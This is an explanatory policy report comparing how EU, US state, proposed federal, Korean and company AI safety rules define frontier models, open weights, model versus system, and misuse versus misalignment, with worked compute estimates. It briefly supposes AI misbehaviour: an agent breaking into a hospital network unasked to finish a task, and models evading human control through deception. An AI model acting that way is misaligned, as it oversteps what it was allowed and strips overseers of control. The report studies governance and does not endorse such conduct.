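# Contested category boundaries in AI safety rules: open and closed, frontier and non-frontier, model and system, misuse and misalignment

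## Four boundaries in AI safety rules and how to test them

AI safety rules are the laws, regulations and company policies that governments and developers use to try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Almost all of them start by defining which models, companies or events their requirements cover. Four boundaries recur in these definitions: open versus closed weights, frontier versus non-frontier models, model versus system, and misuse versus misalignment. People disagree about where to draw each boundary and whether it marks a real difference in danger or mainly suits the parties who drew it.

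Senate Bill 1047, a California bill of 2024, shows how a definition can determine which developers have duties. Suppose two language models have the same scores on every standard test. Training one took slightly more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million, while the other's developer used more efficient methods and needed half as many operations. The draft that the state Senate passed in May 2024 would have given both developers duties, because it also covered models likely to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model of 2024. The final text kept the operation count, dropped the performance comparison and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, so the developer of the efficient model would have had no duties. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* links the amendments to pushback from critics who argued that the bill would stifle innovation. Governor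 Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

### The four boundaries

A language model learns by adjusting billions of numbers, called its weights. The weights and the model's architecture (the fixed plan of its calculations) determine what the model does, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though its developer may keep the training data and code secret. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through a service that the developer or its partners run. The operator of a service can monitor requests, refuse some of them and cut off a customer. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, and whoever has them can retrain the model to remove the developer's restraints. Open weights also let outsiders study a model closely and build on it without asking permission. The marginal risk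 of a release is the danger it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other technology.

The frontier boundary separates the most capable models of their time from the rest. Capability is hard to measure, so several laws instead use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is a fixed amount above which a duty or presumption applies. The EU AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP belongs to its class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie their own safety policies to what a model can do, and says that neither approach offers much guidance on who downstream may obtain the capability. "Frontier" can also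 mean the least understood models. US chemicals law uses a similar idea, requiring a manufacturer to get a licence for any substance missing from the regulator's list of known ones. Under a similar scheme for AI, a model would leave the frontier class once regulators had become familiar with it, however capable it was.

An AI model, in the narrow sense, is the trained weights and the architecture. An AI system is the model together with its interface, tools, filters and other components. The same model can be part of a homework helper and of an agent that runs commands on a company's servers. Safeguards are measures that stop or detect harmful use, and developers train some into the model and build others around it. So whether a product counts as dangerous can depend on whether the assessment includes its filters. The definition in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023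 and his successor revoked, covered models with dangerous abilities even if users could reach them only through technical safeguards.

Misuse is harm that a person directs an AI system to cause. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend. A person who has a model write an attack on a hospital network is misusing it. An agent that breaks into the network without being asked, because doing so helps it finish another task, is misaligned. These two categories do not cover every AI risk. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2023) reports a conventional division of AI risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks, which are harms that come from how AI changes the setting in which people and states act. Rules also do not always separate misuse from misalignment. The executive order's definition listed help with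 chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks and the evasion of human control together.

### What people use a boundary for

The most visible use of a boundary is to determine which models a developer must test, report or secure. The developer therefore has to know in advance which side of the boundary its model is on. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field's terms, mentions this as a possible requirement for regulatory definitions, ideally with the developer knowing before it builds the model. Training compute meets this requirement better than capability does, because a developer can estimate compute before training starts but mostly cannot measure capability until training is over. Many duties also apply only when a model is released, so they do not cover internal deployment, which is a developer's own use of an unreleased model.

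Categories are also used to assign responsibility after something has gone wrong. "Misuse" assigns it to the user and "misalignment" to the developer, while the line between model and system divides blame between the company that trained the weights and the company that built a product on them. These judgments can be made once the facts are known, and they can be more nuanced than a numerical threshold.

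Boundaries also affect where attention and research money go, often with no law involved. If a funder regards misuse as a problem for the police and misalignment as the scientific problem, its grants will go to misalignment. A taxonomy made for research may be a poor guide for a regulator. Schuett set aside one survey of the safety-relevant characteristics of AI partly because it excluded "the malicious or careless use of a correctly-functioning system", which a lawmaker could hardly ignore.

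### Why law uses bright lines, and what they cost

Legal writers distinguish rules, whose content is set in advance, from standards, which leave much of their content to whoever applies them later. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive safely is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Rules typically cost more to write, while standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the courts that judge them afterwards. People are also more likely to comply with the law when finding out what it requires is inexpensive. A rule is written only once, so the expense is easiest to justify when the rule will cover a great many cases. This is one argument against bright-line rules in AI, because only a small number of companies train the largest models.

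Cost is only part of the appeal, though. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as an entrenched generalisation. Every rule has a justification. For a minimum driving age of sixteen, it is that only responsible people should drive. Age tracks responsibility imperfectly, so the rule keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults on. An official could correct both mistakes case by case by applying the rule's purpose, but one who treats the rule as entrenched follows it even where it gives the wrong answer. Schauer illustrates how far this can go with *United States v. Locke*, in which a badly drafted statute required a filing "before December 31" and the Supreme Court enforced that wording against plaintiffs who filed on December 31.

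This makes sense, though it looks perverse, because a developer with good lawyers can always explain why its own model is safe, and a numerical threshold stays the same whatever the explanation. Much of Schauer's interest in rules is in how they allocate power, and an entrenched threshold takes power away from both the regulator and the regulated company. Rules also need not be absolute. Schauer thinks that American law mostly treats them as presumptions, which give way to a strong enough reason, and the European threshold is also a presumption.

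Schuett calls a definition over-inclusive if it includes cases that do not need regulation, given the regulation's objective, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. He derives the ban on over-inclusion from the legal principle of proportionality and the ban on under-inclusion from the need for a law to be effective. He also asks that definitions be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" fail badly by these criteria. Many cover harmless game-playing programs, and some, by requiring that a system achieve its goals, would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. Schuett proposes defining scope by the causes of risk, namely technique, application and capability. He finds each of the three under-inclusive when used alone and recommends combining them.

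Officials correct over-inclusion more easily than under-inclusion. Schauer notes that letting a well-behaved guide dog into a restaurant marked "No dogs allowed" seems a modest use of authority, while applying the same sign to bears and pigs seems a bolder one. If regulators behave similarly, they will exempt a harmless model above a threshold more readily than they will regulate a dangerous one below it.

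Any threshold will produce some errors because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes, most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides them at a single point. Compute thresholds are also indirect, since they use compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that definitions that stack proxies in this way can easily stop serving their purpose. The European threshold relies on compute figures from the developers themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the conditions for that threshold to work, including that someone can reliably measure or report the compute and that the threshold separates higher-risk systems from lower-risk ones.

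A proxy can fail because technology changes or because somebody games it. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it initially defined as machines capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, and although the government updated the threshold six times within a decade, the controls grew less effective. Eventually the unit of measurement itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s was gamed. It banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without, strictly, putting them in orbit. The treaty's wording picked out the wrong feature, and there was no number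 to update. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* classifies both cases as "governance misspecification".

Compute thresholds can fail in both ways. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capability below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model answers rather than during training. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to use all four, so a company can stay below the threshold without intending to evade it. *Beyond Training* still describes compute thresholds as a useful first screen for models that may be highly capable.

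### How a term is used and how it should be used

Arguments about boundaries often conflate where people draw a line with where it would be best to draw it. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) separates these two questions in discussing the boundary of the whole field.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's descriptive question is what "AI safety" covers in practice. They borrow the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between the manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, and the operative concept, which governs how they sort cases. Many AI safety researchers would agree that their field covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Yet the mission statements and influential papers that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote often confine the field to catastrophic risks from future systems or treat it as a branch of safety engineering. Work on bias,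 privacy or misinformation then counts as marginal, although it fits the broader definition. Because this evidence comes from selected quotations, it shows that the narrower usage exists and is prominent, but not how common it is.

They also ask which concept would be best to have. They think a good concept should explain why the field's central projects belong together and should help to reduce harm, and they favour the broad definition for both reasons. Language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training text, and a definition that covers only the bomb-making instructions obscures this common cause. They also expect a research community that ranks projects purely by expected harm reduction to reduce harm more than communities that consider only catastrophic risks or only engineering methods. Some may worry that work on catastrophes would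 suffer. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and could still be prioritised on merit, though they suspect that it often would not be.

An unrestricted search will do at least as well as a restricted one if the searchers judge merit correctly, but they may not. Funders may overrate harms that are close and measurable, in which case reserving a fixed share of funding for remote catastrophes could reduce total harm. This is the familiar argument for a rule over case-by-case judgment, and it depends on how people err, which conceptual analysis can't settle. Even so, how people use a term and how they should use it are separate questions, and this applies to many terms besides the name of the field. For example, whether regulators call a model "frontier" when it passes 10^26 FLOP is a separate question from whether they should.

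Harding and Kirk-Giannini also raise the suspicion that limiting "safety" to future catastrophe serves developers' interests, because developers can then talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. Critics call this safety-washing.

### Tests for a boundary

A boundary is tendentious when people present it as neutral description although its placement favours a particular party or conclusion. This need not involve bad faith. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* cites work by Murdick and others, who found that the choice of definition for "AI research" affects the measures by which people judge which country is ahead. A tendentious boundary may also follow risk in part, so the label does not settle whether a rule is a good one. Four questions do more to settle it:

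- Does the boundary separate cases that differ in how likely or how severe the harm is?
- Does it survive deliberate attempts to fall on the favoured side?
- Who proposed it, and who gains from it?
- Would another boundary do better at the same cost?

An invented example shows how the answers interact. Suppose there are ten models in the world. Their training compute, in units of 10^25 FLOP, is 30, 20, 14, 11, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1. The models at 30, 14 and 5 are dangerous and the other seven are harmless. A threshold at 10 catches four models, two of them dangerous. It therefore burdens two of the seven harmless models, an over-inclusion rate of 29%, and misses one of the three dangerous ones, an under-inclusion rate of 33%. (Half of the models it catches are harmless, which sounds much worse and describes the same line, so it matters which total a percentage refers to.) Moving the threshold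 gives these results:

| Threshold (10^25 FLOP) | Models caught | Harmless models caught | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 4 of 7 (57%) | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| 10 | 4 | 2 of 7 (29%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| 12 | 3 | 1 of 7 (14%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| 25 | 1 | 0 of 7 (0%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

The threshold at 12 is better than the one at 10, since it misses no additional dangerous models and regulates one fewer harmless model. The choice between 12 and 4 depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let c be the harm from regulating a harmless model and m the expected harm from missing a dangerous one. The total is c + m for the threshold at 12 and 4c for the threshold at 4, so the threshold at 4 is better whenever m is more than three times c. Two people who agree about every model on the list can still disagree about the threshold because they weigh the two errors differently.

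If the developer of the dangerous model at 14 rebuilds it with only 9 units and no loss of ability, the thresholds at 10 and 12 both miss it, and their under-inclusion rate doubles to 67%. The threshold at 4 still catches all three dangerous models. A threshold that looks wasteful at first may therefore be the only one that still works after developers adapt.

In the same example, a company's motive reveals little about whether its proposed threshold is better. Suppose that the threshold is 10, before any rebuilding, and the company with the harmless model at 11 lobbies to raise it to 12. The company wants to escape the duty, but its proposal is still an improvement. Suppose next that the company with the dangerous model at 14 asks for a threshold of 15, using the same argument about protecting innovation. Compared with 12, a threshold of 15 exempts no additional harmless models, but it does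 exempt the dangerous model at 14. Both companies act from self-interest, so only the facts about the models can show which proposal is better.

Nobody has a list of which models are dangerous, and much of the evidence about a model, including its reported compute, comes from the company that made it. A company's motives don't make its proposal wrong, but they are a good reason to want someone else to check its numbers.

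## What the laws and company frameworks say

### The European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models and companies that provide AI systems. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that others can build into their own products. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, suggested a rough test in guidelines of July 2025: the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content.

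General-purpose models with systemic risk form a smaller class with heavier duties. A model belongs to it if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition is relative, so the class should move as the best models improve, but the presumption's threshold of 10^25 FLOP stays fixed until somebody changes it. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then try to rebut the presumption by demonstrating, as Maldonado describes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, that its model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model stays in the class.

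The Commission can still designate a model below 10^25 FLOP after weighing seven criteria. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of users among them. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so popularity can count towards designation as well as ability. The Commission can also amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The Act does not limit it to raising the threshold.

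Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two of the four general duties, documentation and information for downstream companies, but still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, so open weights alone are not enough. The guidelines exclude licences restricted to research or to users below a certain size. Meta's Llama licences would fail this test because they required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, although anyone could download the weights. Under the guidelines, providers that charge for the model are not exempt either.

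The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Their providers owe all four general duties, whether or not the model is open, and must also evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. European law therefore exempts open models from only some documentation duties, and only below the frontier boundary. Part of the burden of this exemption falls on whoever builds a product on an open model, since the developer doesn't owe them the information that a closed developer would.

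For AI systems, the Act's duties depend mainly on use. A tool that ranks job applicants is a "high-risk" system whether the model inside it took 10^22 or 10^26 operations to train. A company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one. So if an employer's software supplier builds a general chatbot into a hiring tool, the supplier is responsible for the tool and the chatbot's developer is responsible for the model.

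Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, somebody who fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines use a third of the threshold for that type of model instead. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP for any other. The Commission calls the criterion indicative and expects few modifications to meet it at present. The criterion is easy to apply, but it measures the amount of training and not its effect, so a person who removes a model's safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning doesn't become a provider.

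The Commission published a code of practice alongside these rules that details what "systemic risk" means. It names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Misuse and misalignment therefore share one assessment procedure. The code is not law, though providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance. It binds only the companies that signed it, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). A later package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, removed the Commission's power to make such a code generally valid.

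### The American states

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. A foundation model is roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model. The count includes the original training run and, according to the California Department of Technology, any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law has no presumption for developers to rebut, and it gives regulators no power to designate a model below the threshold as a frontier model.

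The law then divides developers by revenue. All of them must publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model, covering, for example, its intended uses and restrictions on use. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that California requires these disclosures on a public website, while comparable EU disclosures go to regulators. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue are "large" and must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), they must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Two companies that train equally dangerous models could therefore have quite different obligations if only one has revenue above $500 million.

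The definition is also hard to change. An earlier draft in the CalMatters record would have let the Attorney General update the definition of "foundation model". Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year from 2027 and makes recommendations, but any change is left to the legislature.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed agreed amendments on March 27, 2026, which replaced its definition of covered models with California's language. Before the amendments, Maldonado writes, the Act combined a compute threshold similar to California's with a floor of $100 million in compute costs, and it also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. The Act now covers models that pass the compute threshold for less than $100 million, but it excludes a small distilled model with much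 of a frontier model's ability unless that model's own training passes 10^26 operations. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York, unlike California, gives a financial regulator broad power to make further rules, so the two laws may still diverge.

Illinois followed with SB 315, whose definition matches California's, by Maldonado's account. None of these definitions mentions whether the weights are open.

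### The federal bill

The current federal proposal began as part of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. In *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July that the frontier provisions had become a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill, H.R. 9925, will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

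The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts developers differently. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would be large under the federal bill but not under California's law. A firm with $600 million in annual revenue and $500 million in AI spending over three years would be large in California but in the lowest federal tier. Spending seems a better guide than revenue to what a company might build, though neither figure describes the model.

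The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the bill's duties for each tier of developer. Every frontier developer would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also publish a safety framework, pay for an annual audit and report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use. Very large developers would retain a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The test of adequacy would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the size of its developer. The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations of these kinds on developers, and the summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois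 as targets.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce could change the thresholds by regulation, but only upwards. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set them so that they cover the developers and models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which would be a reason to lower the compute threshold. Falling hardware costs and inflation might justify raising some of the thresholds. If the Under Secretary concluded that dangerous models had appeared below 10^26 operations, he or she would have to ask Congress to lower the compute threshold.

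The bill does not exempt open-weight models. Its three examples of a "substantial modification" are releasing a model's weights, enabling fine-tuning, and adding a new feature. A company that opened a previously closed frontier model would therefore have to publish a new transparency report if the change called for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. However, the cybersecurity part of a developer's framework has to protect only "nonpublic" weights, so it does not have to cover weights the developer has published.

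The bill also includes its own version of marginal risk, excluding harm from information that is publicly accessible in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Instructions that anyone can find in a library are therefore excluded, but a developer could not invoke this exclusion by pointing out that a rival's open model already gives the same answers. The developer might try another clause, which covers help with weapons only where the assistance "is not publicly available", but the bill doesn't explain how the two clauses fit together.

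The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes both misuse and misalignment. It covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in which a model helps somebody make or release a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The second category applies regardless of intent, so it includes an agent that attacks a bank without human supervision, whether a criminal launched it or it acted unprompted.

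California's definition is almost the same but omits cyber weapons from the first category. Under it, a cyberattack is a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful oversight. An attack in which a hacker directs a frontier model step by step therefore falls outside the definition, even if it does the same damage as one the hacker leaves the model to carry out alone.

### Korea and the twenty-jurisdiction survey

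Outside the EU, Korea's framework act and its 2026 enforcement decree come closest to the EU's approach. The decree sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute for its main safety duties. Schwab and colleagues report that Korea, like the EU, can also designate models, and that it adds a test of how people use the AI. Korea's duties fall on "AI business operators", which include both developers and deployers, so the division between model and system matters less there.

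Schwab and colleagues read the primary texts of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, and coded what each provision requires and of whom. Seventeen jurisdictions defined general-purpose AI or a similar class. Fifteen of those cover a model if it fits a written description, such as "generative AI", or produces a certain kind of content. The other two, the EU and Korea, use a threshold or a designation. Elsewhere, whether a model is covered usually makes little difference. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments imposed duties without defining general-purpose AI at all.

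The boundary between model and system is even less settled. Half of the 52 definitions described a model, and four described a system in the EU's sense. Eight more used the word "system" but listed properties of a model. The EU was the only jurisdiction to separate the two in binding law, and the only one to legally require model developers to evaluate their models. Elsewhere, it is often unclear whether a rule applies to the company that trained a model, the company that built a product on it, or both.

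Schwab and colleagues built their coding scheme partly from the EU Act, which they acknowledge makes the EU look more complete. They chose the sample for its range, so the shares don't describe the world as a whole. They also relied on AI-assisted translation for Korean and several other languages. The coding scheme is less likely to have skewed the finding that only two jurisdictions use thresholds, because a text either contains a compute figure or doesn't.

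The survey includes only jurisdictions without a frontier developer, and it defines "frontier" using California's threshold of 10^26 operations. France and Canada qualify because the estimated compute of their leading developers, Mistral and Cohere, is below that threshold. Under the European threshold, which is ten times lower, France or Canada might have been excluded.

The table sets the regimes side by side.

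| Regime | Where the class begins | Exemptions and other routes | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | About 10^23 FLOP (guideline) | Open-source models exempt from the first two duties | Documentation; information for system builders; copyright policy; training summary |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Provider can rebut; Commission can designate smaller models; no open-source exemption | All of the above, plus evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity |
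| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Framework duties only above $500 million annual revenue | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, a safety framework and internal-use summaries |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Above 10^26 operations | Heaviest duties only for large developers, as in California | Disclosures and incident reports; for large developers, a safety framework |
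| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 operations | None in the definition | Closely related to California's |
| Federal FRONTIER bill | Above 10^26 operations | Two higher tiers set by revenue and AI spending | Transparency and incident reports; then framework and audit; then independent verification |
| Korea | 10^26 FLOP | Power to designate; test of use | Risk assessment and risk management |
| Fifteen other surveyed jurisdictions | A written description or type of content | Varies | Mostly non-binding |

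### Company frameworks

The laws define which developers they cover but mostly let those developers decide how much risk is acceptable. California requires a large developer's framework to describe the company's own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk (Counsel Stack, 2025). Compute plays a minor part in these internal thresholds. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, used a fourfold increase in effective compute as one trigger for a full round of testing, and the precautions then depended on the test results.

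The three leading companies set thresholds for different sets of dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 had them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. It treated cyber operations as a capability to watch, without a formal threshold. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covered the same weapons as Anthropic's policy, along with cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. A model that was good only at hacking could therefore have crossed a formal threshold at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not at Anthropic.

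"Severe" also meant different things. OpenAI reserved the word for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. An incident with 200 deaths would be catastrophic under California's law but far from severe under OpenAI's framework, and the company's thresholds determine when extra safeguards are needed.

The company frameworks separated misuse from misalignment in different ways. OpenAI sorted dangers by capability, then listed safeguards against malicious users separately from those against a misaligned model. This makes sense for a capability like hacking, which is dangerous whether a criminal or a misaligned model uses it. Google DeepMind separated the dangers themselves. It set definite thresholds for misuse but described its approach to misalignment as exploratory, looking for signs that a model could reason its way around human control. Under Anthropic's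 2025 policy, a model that reached the weapons thresholds needed protections against misuse. For a model that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. A new version in February 2026 relied more on periodic risk reports.

All three had firmer procedures for misuse than for misalignment. That could reflect a judgment that misuse is more pressing, or just that it is easier to test whether a model will explain how to grow a pathogen than whether it has aims of its own.

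The companies also assessed the model and the system in two stages before deciding on a release. They first tried to find out the most a model could do, often by testing versions with tools attached and without the usual refusals. They then judged whether the safeguards around the product were sufficient for release. Far fewer of these safeguards are available for open weights. OpenAI's framework therefore listed releasing weights, enabling fine-tuning and adding significant features as changes that could require a new assessment. The FRONTIER bill uses nearly the same three examples.

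### One model under every regime

Suppose a firm with $100 million in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights under a fully open licence.

The model's compute is five times the EU threshold, so the Act presumes it poses systemic risk. Despite its modest revenue, the firm must notify the Commission, loses the open-source exemption and must meet the full set of duties. Fines for model providers can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this firm the maximum is €15 million, well over a tenth of its revenue.

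The firm would have a reasonable case for rebuttal. According to Maldonado, xAI's Grok 3 passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, so a model with half that compute may be some way behind the best. If the Commission accepted this argument about relative capability, the model would become an ordinary general-purpose model and regain the open-source exemption, and the firm would need only a copyright policy and a training summary in Europe.

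The model is not a frontier model under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and those laws place no obligations on the firm. The federal bill would place none on it either, and the Secretary of Commerce could not use the bill's emergency power to stop work on the model, however dangerous it proved to be. In Korea the model falls below the compute threshold, though the power to designate leaves some uncertainty. In most of the remaining jurisdictions it would fit a description of generative AI, usually in a document without legal force. The company frameworks bind only the companies that wrote them. If OpenAI had trained the same model, its framework would have required testing for dangerous capabilities before release.

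If the firm had used slightly more than twice the compute, it would be a frontier developer in California but not a large one, so it would have to publish a transparency report but would not need a safety framework. The federal bill would also put it in the lowest tier, unless it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years.

A second company might download the weights and train them further with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The EU guidelines would make it the provider of the new model, because its share is far more than a third of the original compute. In California, the new model would be a frontier model, since the definition counts the original run, but it may have no frontier developer. As Counsel Stack gives the definition, a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, and on a plain reading neither company meets that condition.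 The federal wording is looser and could support either answer.

The first firm's weights are the same file everywhere, but EU law presumes that they are among the most capable in the world, while California's frontier law doesn't cover them. One of the thresholds may be badly placed, or the two legislatures may be worried about different mistakes. The texts can't settle this, because they specify how to treat a model once it is in a category but contain no evidence about how dangerous the models on either side of the threshold are.

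## Measurements of training compute and capability

### How a danger became a number

The EU and California both use training compute to identify the most advanced models, but the term "frontier AI" originally referred to potential danger. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, used it for highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples included letting a non-expert design a new biological weapon and evading human control through deception. The researchers chose the word "could" so that precautions would begin before anyone knew whether a model had such capabilities. They left out narrow models, such as one that searches for toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted rules might suit those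 better.

A developer can't easily apply this definition to a model that doesn't exist yet. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to know before training whether a rule would cover them, but knew of no rigorous way to predict which planned models would be dangerous. In an appendix, they discuss several regulatory definitions and say that none seems "fully satisfying". The simplest would cover every foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP. Compute correlated with the breadth and depth of a model's abilities, and developers planned it in advance. It was also expensive, so a company that could afford that much could probably afford to comply.

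Executive Order 14110 used the same figure in October 2023, and the American state laws use it now. The figure can't have come from measurements of danger at that level, because GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had used about a fifth of that compute, according to later estimates.

Some of the white paper's authors preferred to define the frontier as development that aims at new capabilities, for example by using more compute than any deployed system. The term could therefore mean either "dangerous" or "most advanced" from the start. Compute is a reasonable guide to which companies are attempting something new, but it is much harder to establish whether it also tracks danger.

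### Estimating a model's training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also requires working out how to change each parameter, which takes about four more, for a total of about six. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network, so for these the formula uses the number of active parameters, meaning those used for a given token.

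An outsider who doesn't know a model's design can estimate its training compute from the hardware. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 such chips, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

Two models from 2024 illustrate the formula. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

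6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, gives the same figure. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token. Its training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Llama 3.1 405B's training compute was nearly four times the EU threshold, and DeepSeek-V3's was a third of it. DeepSeek trained V3 further to make R1, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) reports that R1's benchmark results at release were close to those of the frontier models of the time. The further training was probably too small to move R1 over the threshold. A joint article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimates that the extra training for R1-Zero, a sibling of R1, used about a fifth as much compute as V3's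 pre-training, for a total of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A model near the frontier in early 2025 was thus well below the lower of the two main thresholds.

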